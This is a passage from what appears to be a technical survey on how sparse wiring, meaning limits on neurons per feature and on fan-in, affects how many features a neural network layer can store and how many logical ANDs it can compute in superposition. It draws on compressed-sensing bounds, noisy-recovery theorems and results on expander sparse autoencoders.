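For weights of zero and one, a short calculation shows where the square comes from. Suppose a neuron connects to *s* features, each with the value 1, and all other features are zero. The input then has length √*s*. If each feature connects to *r* neurons, each nonzero weight has to be 1/√*r* after scaling to preserve the length of single features, so this neuron's activation is *s*/√*r*. With 20 active features and 12 neurons per feature, the activation is 5.8, which is more than the input's length of 4.5. So *r* must be at least about *s*. The active features also make *s* · *r* connections in total, and unless the layer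 has roughly that many neurons, contributions add up on the same neurons and make the layer's activation vector too long. Together these conditions require about *s*² neurons. RIP-1 doesn't have this problem, because contributions of the same sign can add up on a neuron without changing the total.

Negative weights reduce the number of neurons but not the number of connections. Nelson and Nguyễn proved that, for nearly all values of *s*, a RIP-2 matrix with the fewest possible rows, of order *s* · log(*m*/*s*), needs on the order of *s* · log(*m*/*s*) nonzeros in each column, so every feature has to reach a constant fraction of the layer. The table compares the known constructions, without constant factors, and gives values for 100,000 features with 20 active.

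| Property | Weights | Neurons | Neurons per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIP-2 | Either sign | *s* · log(*m*/*s*) ≈ 170 | *s* · log(*m*/*s*) ≈ 170 |
| RIP-2 | None negative | *s*² · log(*m*/*s*) ≈ 3,400 | *s* · log(*m*/*s*) ≈ 170 |
| RIP-1 | 0 or 1 | *s* · log(*m*/*s*) ≈ 170 | log(*m*/*s*) ≈ 8.5 |

If the inputs are exactly sparse and the activations are exact, either property is enough for perfect recovery, so the extra connections don't help. They may matter when the activations are noisy, which the next section covers.

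Dense wiring is also largely redundant in any layer that has RIP-1. In *On Model-Based RIP-1 Matrices*, Indyk and Razenshteyn (2013) take any such matrix and divide its features into groups of *s*. Within each group, every neuron keeps only its strongest connection. They show that the deleted connections carry little of the total weight. At least a third of the features lose little weight and keep at most 3*n*/*s* connections each. The matrix restricted to those features still has RIP-1, with up to ten times the distortion. When *n* is near its minimum, *n*/*s* is of order log(*m*/*s*). However, the theorem may discard up to two thirds of the features, and it doesn't apply to dense Gaussian wiring, which lacks RIP-1.

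Thinning can't go much further. Indyk and Razenshteyn also reproduce a bound by Nachin that relates the number of neurons per feature to the size of the layer:

*r* · log(*n*/(*r* · *s*)) ≥ constant · log(*m*/*s*)

In a layer with the fewest possible neurons, the number of neurons each feature reaches, *r*, must be at least of order log(*m*/*s*), where *m* is the total number of features and *s* is the number active at once. The active features reach at most *r* · *s* neurons, and if *r* is too small, there aren't enough distinguishable patterns for all the sparse inputs.

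### Limiting features per neuron costs far more

So a limit on the number of neurons per feature has little effect until it drops to roughly log(*m*/*s*). By contrast, if each neuron can connect to at most *c* features, the layer needs at least *m* · *r*/*c* neurons, because the connection count is *m* · *r* = *n* · *c*. This minimum grows in proportion to the number of features instead of its logarithm.

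Suppose there are *m* = 100,000 features, *s* = 20 of them are active, and each connects to 12 neurons, which is about log₂(*m*/*s*). This gives 1.2 million connections. (The figures in this example are arithmetic, not published results.) In a layer of 1,000 neurons, about six times *s* · ln(*m*/*s*), each neuron reads 1,200 features on average, and the layer uses only 1.2 per cent of the weights of a dense layer. If each neuron may read at most 50 features, the layer needs 24,000 neurons for the same connections. With twice as many features, still at 12 neurons per feature, the capped layer needs 48,000.

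The cap on connections wastes neurons because a neuron carries information about the active features only if it connects to at least one of them. A neuron connected to 1,200 features receives an active one on about 21 per cent of inputs, and a neuron connected to 50 features does so on about 1 per cent. Combining the smallest *n* with the smallest *r* gives a fan-in of order *m*/*s*, which is 5,000 here, ignoring constant factors. At that fan-in, a neuron receives about one active feature per input.

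Using 24,000 neurons instead of 1,000 does reduce collisions, from about 20 per cent of the connections of a random set of 40 features to 1 per cent. The recovery theorem requires this share to be below a sixth for every set of 40, so it doesn't cover the 1,000-neuron layer. Random inputs would probably still be recoverable there, since the experiments succeeded well beyond what worst-case theorems guarantee. Nachin's bound also allows a wider layer to use fewer neurons per feature. With six instead of 12, the cap of 50 would require at least 12,000 neurons, but that minimum would still grow in proportion to *m*.

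### A network layer can't run a linear program

The recovery theorems assume a decoder that solves a linear program or refines its answer over many steps. The next layer of a network has only one step, in which each neuron takes a weighted sum and applies a ReLU. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) ask how many neurons a layer needs if a weighted sum must recover each feature, within a fixed error, on every *s*-sparse input. They show that it needs at least on the order of (*s*²/log *s*) · log(*m*/*s*), and that *s*² · log *m* is enough. The number of neurons needed therefore grows almost quadratically with the number of active features, rather than linearly as in the recovery theorems.

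Dense random signs can keep every overlap below ε/*s*, so *s* active features together cause an error below ε. This gives the upper limit. The lower limit must also hold for read-offs that differ from the features' own directions. The leaks from each feature into each read-off form an *m* by *m* table, whose rank is at most *n* because the leaks pass through only *n* neurons. A theorem by Alon implies that if *n* is too small, every large enough group of features contains a pair with a leak above ε/*s*. There are then enough such pairs that some feature receives leaks this large from at least 2*s* others. At least *s* of those leaks have the same sign, so activating the *s* features that cause them makes the error exceed ε.

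Adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't improve the scaling. For on-off features, Garg and colleagues prove nearly the same lower bound when the reading only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold. A ReLU never reverses the order of two sums, so it can't separate inputs that the weighted sum puts in the wrong order.

Reading in one step also raises the number of neurons that each feature must reach. Another theorem by Nelson and Nguyễn implies that to keep all overlaps below about 1/*s*, each feature must reach at least on the order of *s* · log *m*/log *s* neurons, unless the layer has nearly as many neurons as features. Allowing negative weights doesn't lower this number.

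Sparse wiring can still recover features. Suppose features are on or off, each has 21 neurons with equal positive weights, and no two share more than one neuron. When 20 features are active, the readout is at least 1 for a present feature and at most 20/21 for an absent one, so a threshold separates them on every input. Extending the previous section's numbered groups to 21 groups of 317 neurons stores 100,489 features this way, using 6,657 neurons with a fan-in of 317. If each feature has 41 neurons and any two may share two, 1,927 neurons are enough, with a fan-in of about 2,200. If fan-in is capped at 50, the version with 21 neurons per feature needs about 42,000 neurons. These designs use a standard code from combinatorics, and the sizes are our own arithmetic. However, the margin between 20/21 and 1 is very thin, and the scheme would fail for features with graded values.

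With positive weights of this kind, the cap *c* must be larger than the number of active features *s*. When there are more features than neurons, some feature shares all of its neurons with other features. If it connects to *s* neurons or fewer, then *s* other features can activate all of them, and the feature reads as present when it is absent. So *r*, the number of neurons each feature connects to, must exceed *s*, and superposition requires *c* to exceed *r*. A layer with 20 active features and a cap of 20 can't use superposition and still read every input correctly in this way.

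Typical inputs are easier to recover than the worst ones. In the 1,000-neuron layer with random wiring and 12 neurons per feature, a typical input with 20 active on-off features gives only three or four inactive features a readout of 1 or more.

### Expander sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that approximates each of a language model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, each direction can have a nonzero entry in every channel of the residual stream. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) restricts each direction to *r* channels, which are chosen at random before training and then fixed. Training sets only the values in those channels. The encoder uses the same weights to compute a coefficient for each direction and keeps the 64 largest.

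The dictionary for the language model Qwen2.5-3B has 16,384 directions in 2,048 channels. With seven channels per direction, it has 114,688 learned values instead of about 33.6 million, or 293 times fewer. Each channel then belongs to 56 directions on average.

Mendoza-Smith measures quality by putting the approximation back into the language model and checking how well the model then predicts text. A score of 1 means the model predicts as well as with its original activations, and 0 means it does no better than with all activations set to zero. The table gives scores at layer 12 of two models. The slower decoder, orthogonal matching pursuit, picks one direction at a time and refits all the values after each choice.

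| Channels per direction | Qwen2.5-3B, encoder | Qwen2.5-3B, slower decoder | Llama-3.2-1B, encoder | Llama-3.2-1B, slower decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.828 | 0.901 | 0.608 | 0.726 |
| 30 | 0.894 | 0.914 | 0.707 | 0.765 |
| 102 | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.758 | 0.798 |
| All 2,048 | 0.983 | not reported | 0.958 | not reported |

With sparse directions, the autoencoder performs modestly worse on Qwen and substantially worse on Llama. In both cases it is fitted to activations from a densely wired model that was already trained, and nothing in that training encouraged features to occupy few channels. We therefore can't infer from these results how well a model could store its features if it had trained under such a limit.

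The slower decoder improves these scores most at seven channels, but reading in one step loses accuracy under dense wiring too. On the smaller model Pythia-70M, the slower decoder reduced the reconstruction error by about a fifth with seven channels per direction and by about a quarter with 50, 200 or all 512, so sparse directions did not benefit more there. Among the versions of this decoder that chose one direction at a time, the fastest took about 135 times as long as the encoder.

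Mendoza-Smith found that none of these trained autoencoders met the conditions of the paper's recovery theorems, and offers the theorems as motivation for the design. The autoencoders missed those conditions by a wide margin. On Pythia-70M, 64 active directions with seven channels each made 448 connections to only 512 channels, and typically 36 per cent of the connections collided.

How the channels are chosen matters, at least for larger *r*. As a control, Mendoza-Smith divided Pythia's channels into separate blocks and confined each direction to one block. With 200 channels per direction, only two blocks fit. The share of directions that never became active rose from 0.7 to 6.2 per cent, and the reconstruction error rose from 0.415 to 0.518. With few channels per direction, blocks and random choices gave about the same reconstruction error.

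Another comparison matched a sparse dictionary with a dense one that had the same number of learned values but fewer directions. On Pythia-70M, the sparse dictionary scored 0.10 to 0.21 higher. On Llama with the ordinary encoder, 240 dense directions scored 0.767, and 16,384 sparse directions with 30 channels each scored 0.707. With the slower decoder, the scores were nearly equal, 0.772 and 0.765.

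## When does noise make sparse wiring costly?

The recovery theorems for sparse wiring assume exact activations. When activations contain random errors, a decoder can no longer use small differences between them to tell which features are active, so it needs more evidence about each feature. Wang, Wainwright and Ramchandran (2008), in *Information-theoretic limits on sparse signal recovery*, studied how many noisy measurements any decoder needs to find the nonzero entries of a sparse list, and how that number changes when only a fraction γ of each row of weights is nonzero.

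### The noisy model

The activations are *h* = *Wx* + noise, where the noise is an independent Gaussian error with variance one on each neuron. Exactly *s* of the *m* features are active, every set of *s* features is equally likely, and the decoder must identify the whole set exactly. Every active feature has an absolute value of at least *v*, so *v* is the minimum strength of an active feature relative to the noise.

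Each connection exists with probability γ, so the average fan-in is *c* = γ*m*, and a neuron receives on average γ*s* = *c* · *s*/*m* active features per input. In the running example of *m* = 100,000 features with *s* = 20 active, this average is 1 at a fan-in of 5,000 and 0.01 at a fan-in of 50. At the smaller fan-in, a neuron receives only noise on about 99 per cent of inputs.

The nonzero weights are random, with mean zero and variance 1/γ, so they are larger when the wiring is sparser. This keeps the average signal strength the same at every γ. At a fan-in of 50, a typical nonzero weight is about 45 times as large as in the dense layer.

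### A limit on every decoder

Wang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which limits how well anyone can guess from incomplete information. There are C(*m*, *s*) possible sets of active features, about 2²⁷¹ in the example. If the activations carry *I* bits of information about which set is active, every decoder errs with probability at least

1 − (*I* + 1) / log₂ C(*m*, *s*)

Errors can be rare only if *I* is at least about 270 bits. A layer carries at most *n* times as much information as its most informative neuron, so we need to find how much one neuron can carry.

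If every active feature has the value *v*, a neuron's activation has variance of about 1 + *s* · *v*², of which the noise contributes 1. A normal distribution has the most entropy of any distribution with the same variance, so the neuron carries at most ½ log₂(1 + *s* · *v*²) bits. For *v* = 1 this limit is 2.2 bits, so a layer needs at least 123 neurons.

A sparsely wired neuron usually carries much less information than a densely wired one. On most inputs, none of the features it connects to is active. That outcome was likely anyway, so it rules out few possible sets of active features. When a connected feature is active, the larger weight makes the signal strong, but information grows only with the logarithm of signal strength, so these few inputs can't make up for the rest.

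The proof applies Fano's inequality to two easier problems, because any decoder that solves the full problem can also solve these. In the first, the decoder is given that every active feature has the value *v* and must find which features are active. In the second, it is given all but one of the active features and must find the last among *m* − *s* + 1 candidates. The second problem has far fewer possible answers, but they are harder to tell apart.

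### Three regimes

The table gives the bounds from finding the whole set. H(γ) is the entropy of an event with probability γ.

| Active features a neuron expects, *c* · *s*/*m* | Neurons needed, at least | Effect of sparse wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Grows without limit | (log C(*m*, *s*) − 1) / (½ log(1 + *s* · *v*²)) | None, beyond a constant factor |
| Stays at a constant τ | (log C(*m*, *s*) − 1) / (½ τ log(1 + *s* · *v*²/τ) + ½ log(2πe(τ + 1/12))) | Minor |
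| At most 1 | (log C(*m*, *s*) − 1) / (½ γ*s* log(1 + *v*²/γ) + *s* · H(γ)) | Dramatic if the number falls to zero fast enough |

The formula in the top row holds for every γ. For the problem of finding the last feature, the numerator is log(*m* − *s* + 1) − 1. The denominator is ½ log(1 + *v*²) in general, and ½ γ log(1 + *v*²/γ) + H(γ) in the two sparser cases. The layer has to satisfy whichever bound is largest.

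If a neuron expects a constant number τ of active features, the bound rises by at most a constant factor, roughly 1/τ when τ is below one and the signal is strong. The dramatic increase begins when this expected number shrinks faster than 1/log *s* while *v* does not grow. The information per neuron then goes to zero, and the required number of neurons grows at least in proportion to

(*m*/*c*) · log *m* / log(*m*/*c*)

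Halving the fan-in then nearly doubles the number of neurons.

### Larger weights or more connections

The weights grow as the wiring gets sparser only because Wang and colleagues chose to scale them that way. With weights of fixed size, a neuron with fewer active inputs also has a weaker signal. The next table compares the two choices for 100,000 features, 20 active, with *v* = 1. (We worked out the figures from the published bounds.)

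| Fan-in | Active features a neuron expects | Neurons needed, larger weights | Neurons needed, fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20 | 123 | 123 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 123 | 540 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 1,745 | 43,300 |

With larger weights, a fan-in of 50 raises the minimum 14 times. With fixed weights, it raises the minimum about 350 times.

All of these are lower limits, and 1,745 is certainly too low. In a randomly wired layer of that size, 42 per cent of the features would have no connection, so no decoder could detect them. For all 20 active features to have at least one connection on 99 per cent of inputs, random wiring needs about 15,000 neurons. Spreading the connections evenly would still take 2,000 neurons to give each feature one. At this fan-in, connecting every feature therefore takes more neurons than the information bound requires with larger weights. The noise bound adds a further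 constraint mainly when the weights can't grow.

With fixed weights, each feature also needs a minimum number of neurons. Omidiran and Wainwright (2008), in *High-dimensional subset recovery in noise*, consider a decoder that is given every feature but one. If the missing feature reaches *r* neurons through weights of size 1, the decoder has *r* noisy readings of it, and their average has noise of variance 1/*r*. With 12 neurons and a feature of value *v* = ½ or −½, the decoder gets the sign wrong about 4 per cent of the time. They prove that no method can reliably recover every active feature and its sign unless *r* · *v*² grows without limit as the problem gets larger.

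This argument applies to designed wiring as well as random wiring. The last column of the table does too, because the proof by Wang and colleagues starts from a single weight matrix and averages over random ones only later. If no weight exceeds 1 in size, even well-designed wiring with a fan-in of 50 needs at least 43,300 neurons, or about 22 per feature. Halving *v* roughly quadruples this minimum.

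### How closely a decoder can approach the limit

In 2008 it was open whether the bounds for sparse wiring were tight when only a small share of features is active. Chaabouni and Gamarnik (2025), in *The Price of Sparsity*, largely settled this for the case where the expected number of active features per neuron grows without limit. They keep the weights at a fixed size and use on-off features. They show that the number of neurons needed is about

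2*s* · log(*m*/*s*) / log(*c* · *s*/*m*)

In a dense layer the denominator is log *s*, so sparse wiring multiplies the number by log *s* / log(*c* · *s*/*m*), a factor called the price of sparsity. For 20 active features, this factor is about 1.3 if a neuron connects to ten of them on average and 2.2 if it connects to four. The formula breaks down as that average approaches one.

The two results don't match completely, because the lower bound concerns recovering every set exactly, whereas Chaabouni and Gamarnik prove only that the share of misidentified features goes to zero. Their decoder also compares every possible set with the activations, which takes exponential time in general.

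A faster decoder also has a guarantee, but only for much denser wiring. Omidiran and Wainwright study the Lasso, which fits the activations by least squares while penalising the sum of the absolute feature values. They prove that about 2*s* · log(*m* − *s*) neurons are enough, the same as for dense wiring, if γ falls slowly enough as *m* grows. Their example of a permitted γ is (log log(*m* − *s*) / log(*m* − *s*)) to the power 1/6. For 100,000 features this is 0.77, so each neuron would connect to about three quarters of them. The theorem applies in the limit of large problems and doesn't rule out sparser wiring at this size, but it doesn't guarantee that a fan-in of 50 is enough.

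Chaabouni and Gamarnik also consider a layer whose activations come from dense wiring, while the decoder uses a copy of the weights with most entries deleted. The activations still contain the contributions of the deleted connections, and the decoder can't account for them. When a fixed share of the features is active and the decoder keeps a small fraction ψ of the weights, they prove recovery with on the order of *m*/ψ² neurons. For small ψ that is more neurons than features, so the guarantee doesn't cover superposition. They give no matching lower bound. The guarantees for deleting decoder weights from a dense layer are therefore much weaker than those for building the layer sparsely.

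### What counts as noise in a network

The main sources of error in a trained network are rounding and interference left over from earlier layers. Its layers usually don't add random noise.

Rounding limits how many different patterns a layer can produce. Shi and colleagues point out that with unlimited precision, the number of neurons alone does not limit the number of distinguishable messages. If each activation lies between −*R* and *R* and distinguishable values are at least δ apart, *n* neurons can represent at most (1 + 2*R*/δ)ⁿ distinguishable messages. With 256 values per neuron, 34 neurons can produce enough patterns to give each of the 2²⁷¹ sets its own.

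We extended the calculation to a fan-in of 50, which raises that number to about 1,700 neurons, even with designed wiring and no other noise, because a neuron that is silent on 99 per cent of inputs carries at most about 0.16 bits on average instead of eight. As before, giving each feature a single connection takes more than those 1,700 neurons.

Leftover interference is often much larger than rounding error. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) estimate that reading a feature from a dense random layer in one step leaves interference of around √(*s*/*n*) for *s* active features and *n* neurons, which is 0.14 for 20 active features and 1,000 neurons. The optimal decoders in the theorems can remove much of this interference by decoding all features together, but a layer that reads in one step can't, so the theorems overstate how well networks can recover features.

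Unlike the noise in the theorems, this interference depends on the wiring. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, an analysis of how to fit many small networks into one large one, spreads each small network's neurons over several shared neurons and lets any two small networks share at most one. If we apply its calculation to single features that reach *r* neurons each, two features have a probability of about *r*²/*n* of sharing a neuron, and an overlap of 1/*r* if they do. The average squared overlap is then 1/*n*, whatever *r* is, but sparse wiring concentrates the interference in fewer, larger errors. The bell-shaped noise in the theorems describes these errors poorly.

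In that analysis, the largest errors first appear in the second layer. Signals from active circuits leak into inactive ones and return to the active circuits as noise. A network therefore has to suppress errors between layers, and *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) includes an error-correction circuit for this purpose.

### Can a trained network avoid the cost?

A network can make its weights larger to reduce the effect of noise that enters after the weighted sum, such as rounding to a fixed step. In the model of Wang and colleagues, the larger weights don't increase the total squared weight into a neuron, because each neuron has fewer of them. But in many number formats, rounding error grows with the value being rounded, and larger weights don't help against it.

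Larger weights also don't help against errors already in the inputs, because they amplify the errors and the signal equally. Sparse wiring does help. If each feature arrives with a small independent error, a neuron with *c* inputs collects *c* errors, so its noise variance is proportional to *c*. Cutting the fan-in from 100,000 to 50 makes one active feature stand out about 45 times more clearly against the noise. For a single neuron, this has the same effect as the larger weights in the model. So for independent errors from earlier layers, the column with larger weights is probably the better guide, even if the actual weights stay the same size.

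The theorem also assumes that every set of active features is equally likely. In language, some combinations of features tend to be common and others almost never occur, so there are fewer likely sets to tell apart. Training can take advantage of this through which features end up sharing a neuron. The network may also tolerate a few wrong readings, whereas the theorem treats any mistake as a failure.

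Features also differ in how often they are active. The expected number of active features connected to a neuron is the sum of those features' frequencies, which equals *c* · *s*/*m* only on average. In the example, the average feature is active on 1 input in 5,000, so a typical neuron connected to 50 features has an expected 0.01 active features. If each of those 50 features were active on 1 input in 50, the expected number would be one. A cap of 50 connections could therefore be a large disadvantage for rare features but only a small one for common features.

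## Can neurons with few inputs compute more logical functions than there are neurons?

Computing the AND of two features, unlike storing them, takes a neuron that reads both. The standard test of how far neurons can share this computation is the universal AND task, which is to compute the AND of every pair of *m* on-off inputs when at most *s* of them are active. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues defined the task in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, and *Compressed Computation* (2025) uses a version of it to study the solutions that small networks learn.

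One layer of *n* ReLU neurons receives the inputs. Each pair needs a read-off from the layer, which may add a constant, that comes within ε of the pair's AND on every allowed input. Being on the correct side of a threshold isn't enough. Hänni and colleagues give an example of two features that a threshold separates with no minimum margin, and show that no further layer can make their AND separable.

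The obvious way to compute the AND of every pair of inputs is to give each pair its own two-input neuron. This is exact, but it takes C(*m*, 2) neurons for *m* inputs, or 4,950 when *m* is 100. Nearly all of them are off at any moment (4,947 when three inputs are active), so it seems that pairs could share neurons.

### Random groups of inputs

Hänni and colleagues connect each neuron to a random group of inputs. Each possible connection exists with probability *p* = log²*m*/√*n*, where log is the natural logarithm and *p* no longer means the probability that a feature is active. Every connection has weight 1 and every neuron has bias −1, so a neuron with *k* active inputs outputs *k* − 1, or zero if *k* is zero. A positive output means that at least two inputs in the group are active, but it doesn't show which ones.

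To read out the AND of inputs *i* and *j*, one averages all the neurons connected to both, of which there are about *n* · *p*² = log⁴*m*. Only about log⁶*m*/√*n* of these are also connected to a particular third input, and only about log⁸*m*/*n* to a particular third and fourth. In a wide enough layer, most neurons in the average are therefore connected to no active input other than *i* and *j*.

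The average is never below the correct value, so we only need to check how far it can rise above it.

If *i* and *j* are both active, each neuron in the average outputs 1 plus the number of other active inputs it reads, so the output is too high only for neurons that read a third active input. On the order of *s* · log⁶*m*/√*n* neurons do, and each is too high by less than *s*. Dividing their total error by the log⁴*m* neurons in the average gives an error of order *s*² · log²*m*/√*n*.

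If only one of the two is active, the correct answer is 0. Again, a neuron gives the wrong output only if it also receives a third input that is active, so the same bound applies.

If neither input is active, a neuron outputs something only if it is connected to at least two other active inputs. About *s*² · log⁸*m*/*n* neurons are, so the error is of order *s*³ · log⁴*m*/*n*, which is smaller than the other bound when *n* is large.

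For a fixed *s*, Hänni and colleagues conclude that the layer needs on the order of 1/ε² neurons, times a power of log *m*. For large *m*, the layer therefore has fewer neurons than inputs, and far fewer neurons than the ANDs it computes, whose number grows with the square of *m*.

### A small fraction can be a large number

As *m* grows, each neuron in this construction connects to a smaller fraction of the inputs, but its fan-in still grows almost in proportion to *m*. At the width used in the proof, log⁸*m*/ε², the connection probability *p* is ε/log²*m*, so the fan-in, *p* · *m*, is ε*m*/log²*m*.

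For 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the formula gives *p* ≈ 0.67, so each neuron reads about 67 of the 100 inputs. The construction doesn't work at that size. If one input of a pair is active along with two others, the average read-off is about 2*p* = 1.3, when it should be 0. (The sizes in the rest of this discussion are our own arithmetic, not published results.)

With at most three active inputs, *p* must be about 1/8 to reduce this average error to 1/4. For 100 inputs, the formula then requires about 29,000 neurons, nearly six times as many as one neuron per pair. It starts to require fewer than one per pair at roughly 400 inputs. For a million inputs, it requires about 2.3 million neurons instead of 500 billion, but each neuron connects to 125,000 inputs.

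### What a cap on fan-in costs

For a single layer whose inputs are not in superposition, a short argument (again not a published result) shows that most of the saving depends on the large fan-in.

Take any pair *i* and *j*, switch all other inputs off, and let *F*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) be the pair's read-off. Consider the mixed difference

*F*(1, 1) − *F*(1, 0) − *F*(0, 1) + *F*(0, 0)

A neuron that reads only one of the two inputs, or neither, contributes zero because its terms cancel. If no neuron reads both, the expression is therefore zero, but for a true AND it is 1. The sizes of the errors in the four values must then add up to at least 1, so at least one value is wrong by 1/4 or more. This limit can't be raised, because *x*ᵢ/2 + *x*ⱼ/2 − 1/4 is wrong by exactly 1/4 in all four cases and needs no neuron that reads both inputs.

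Any error below 1/4 thus requires a neuron that reads both inputs, for every pair. A neuron with *c* inputs contains C(*c*, 2) pairs, so

*n* ≥ C(*m*, 2) / C(*c*, 2)

Rearranged, the inequality gives a minimum fan-in of about *m*/√*n* for *n* neurons. The random construction has a fan-in log²*m* times this minimum, so it is close to optimal in this respect. No choice of weights can make the layer very narrow while keeping the fan-in small. If the fan-in is capped at a fixed value, the number of neurons must grow as *m*², as it does with one neuron per pair. Sharing neurons between pairs can reduce that number only by a constant factor.

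The next table gives the minimum for 100 inputs. Its last column assumes that every pair needs 12 common neurons for averaging.

| Fan-in cap | Pairs per neuron | Neurons, one per pair at least | Neurons, 12 per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4,950 | 59,400 |
| 4 | 6 | 825 | 9,900 |
| 6 | 15 | 330 | 3,960 |
| 10 | 45 | 110 | 1,320 |
| 20 | 190 | 27 | 313 |

A layer with 100 inputs can have every pair of inputs share a neuron if it has 825 neurons of four inputs each. The connections follow the same Steiner system used to store 825 features in 100 neurons, but its 100 points are now inputs and its 825 sets are neurons. A layer of 110 neurons with ten inputs each cannot cover every pair, because that would require an affine plane of order ten, a geometric arrangement that a computer search ruled out in 1989.

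### When sharing pays

Connecting every pair of inputs to a shared neuron isn't enough to compute the ANDs accurately. If four inputs share one neuron and no two of them share another, that neuron's output is the same for all six pairs. Averaging over several neurons that each pair shares solves this, provided those neurons' other inputs differ from one to the next.

Suppose there are *m* inputs, each neuron reads *c* of them, and each pair of inputs shares *t* neurons. Computing each pair's AND in a separate neuron takes C(*m*, 2) neurons. Sharing takes at least *t* · C(*m*, 2)/C(*c*, 2), so it saves neurons only if C(*c*, 2) is greater than *t*. If each pair shares 12 neurons, the fan-in must be at least six, which gives 15 pairs per neuron, because a fan-in of five gives only ten. With a fan-in of five or less, computing each AND in a separate neuron takes fewer neurons.

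The number of neurons needed per pair, *t*, depends on the number of active inputs, *s*. In the best case, any third input shares only one neuron with a given pair. Each additional active input then raises the sum of the *t* outputs by at most 1, and the average is between 0 and (*s* − 1)/*t* above the correct value. Subtracting half of that range leaves an error of at most (*s* − 1)/(2*t*), which is below 1/4 if *t* is greater than 2(*s* − 1). Three active inputs therefore require five neurons per pair, and 20 require 39. The computed pairs can outnumber the neurons from a fan-in of four in the first case and ten in the second. A read-off with unequal or negative weights might require fewer neurons per pair.

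Wirings this good exist. A design called an inversive plane arranges 122 points in 1,342 groups of 12, such that any three points appear together in exactly one group. If the points are inputs and each group is a neuron with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, every pair of inputs shares 12 neurons. The layer computes all 7,381 pairwise ANDs, and its error stays below 1/4 on every input with up to six active features. So neurons with 12 inputs can compute 5.5 times as many logical functions as there are neurons. Storage had a similar condition, in which each neuron had to take part in more features than each feature had neurons. The condition for computing pairs is easier to meet, because the number of pairs in a neuron grows with the square of its fan-in.

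Limiting fan-out also sets a minimum number of neurons. If each neuron can send its output to at most *q* read-offs, it can serve at most *q* pairs, so the layer needs at least *t* · C(*m*, 2)/*q* neurons. Each neuron in the design with 122 inputs serves 66 pairs. If its fan-out were limited to 12, like its fan-in, the minimum would again be 7,381 neurons, and the whole saving would be lost. Each input also needs connections to 132 neurons, because it must share a neuron with each of the 121 other inputs 12 times, and each neuron it connects to has only 11 other inputs.

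The universal AND task also favors sharing because it needs every pair in a neuron's group. A real layer would probably need only some of the pairs. If the needed pairs have no inputs in common, a neuron with ten inputs contains at most five of them instead of 45, and sharing saves neurons only if *t* is below five. ANDs of more than two inputs also need larger groups. By the same cancellation argument, computing an AND of three inputs with error below 1/8 requires a neuron that reads all three. There are 161,700 such ANDs among 100 inputs, and computing them all with at most ten inputs per neuron takes at least 1,348 neurons.

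### Dense random weights

Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer with random rather than designed weights, drawn from a Gaussian on every connection and with no biases, also makes every pairwise AND readable, again with on the order of 1/ε² neurons up to logarithmic factors.

Here the read-off for *i* and *j* uses every neuron. It adds the neuron's output if the weights from *i* and *j* have the same sign and subtracts it if they have opposite signs. If *j* is inactive, its weight doesn't affect the neuron's output, but the weight's sign still determines whether the output is added or subtracted. Both signs are equally likely, so the outputs cancel on average. If *i* and *j* are both active, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and weights of opposite signs partly cancel. The sum that enters the ReLU therefore varies more when the signs match, which makes the average output larger,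 and the signal is the difference between this average and the average for opposite signs.

For inputs with two active features, we calculated that a densely wired layer of 1,000 neurons has a typical error of about 0.13. A random layer with a fan-in of ten does about as well on 100 inputs. Its typical error is 0.14 when one input of the pair is active, 0.03 when neither is, and zero when both are. Dense wiring therefore has no clear advantage at this size.

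The dense layer's advantage appears with more inputs. Its typical error doesn't depend on *m*, and its worst error over all pairs grows only slowly with *m*. For 10,000 inputs, 1,000 dense neurons still have a typical error of 0.13, whereas a layer with a fan-in of ten needs at least 1.1 million neurons just for every pair of inputs to share a neuron. However, dense random wiring works poorly when many inputs are active. With 20 active instead of two, it needs about 165,000 neurons for the same accuracy.

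The result also limits what researchers can conclude about trained networks from probes, which are read-offs fitted to a network's activations to test whether some property is present in them. Hänni and colleagues point out that if random weights make every AND readable, finding an AND with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it.

### Inputs that are themselves in superposition

In a deep network, a layer's input features may themselves share channels. The layer then has to extract each feature before it can combine it with others.

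Hänni and colleagues build both steps into one set of weights. Let *W* be the sparse matrix of the random groups, with one row per neuron and one column per feature, and let *R* be the read-off matrix, with one row per feature and one column per channel. Because both steps are linear, the layer can use the product *WR* as its weights. Each neuron's weights are then the sum of the read-offs of all the features in its group:

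weights of neuron *k* = **r**ᵢ + **r**ⱼ + … for the features *i*, *j*, … that it uses

If the read-offs have nonzero entries in all 1,000 channels, a neuron that uses only three features generally needs 1,000 connections. A cap on physical connections therefore restricts such a layer much more than the counts above suggest.

A neuron could read a feature from only some of the channels, but less accurately. Suppose each feature direction has entries of equal size and random sign across the channels. If a neuron reads a feature from all 1,000 channels, another active feature typically interferes with a strength of 0.03. The interference rises to 0.1 with 100 channels and 0.32 with ten. If each feature instead occupies only 12 channels, a neuron that uses 12 features needs up to 144 connections. With a limit of 12 connections, it could read only one feature, so it could not combine features.

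A neuron that reads fewer features collects less interference, just as it collects less of other input errors. In a layer with 1,000 channels and three active features, the total error is about 0.17 for a neuron that reads ten features, 0.45 for one that reads 67, and 1.7 for one that reads 1,000, which is more than the signal of a single active feature.

This limits the random groups. Each neuron uses about *m* · log²*m*/√*n* features. If there are as many channels as neurons, the errors stay small only while each neuron uses fewer than roughly *n* features, so *m* can grow to about *n*^(3/2), ignoring logarithms. This agrees with the paper's abstract, which gives a width of order *m*^(2/3), though its formal theorem for superposed inputs gives a smaller width, √*m*.

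This limit doesn't apply to dense Gaussian weights. Hänni and colleagues prove that such weights handle superposed inputs when *m* is any fixed power of *n*, with an error of about 1/√*n*, as long as *s* stays fixed and all inputs have nearly the same length. If the lengths differ more, the network needs two more layers to equalise them. The strongest of these theorems for superposed inputs therefore relies on fully dense wiring.

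### Correcting errors between layers

Stacking AND layers directly could make their errors grow exponentially with depth. Computing a whole circuit in one layer from ANDs of many inputs avoids stacking, but the width then grows exponentially with the circuit's depth.

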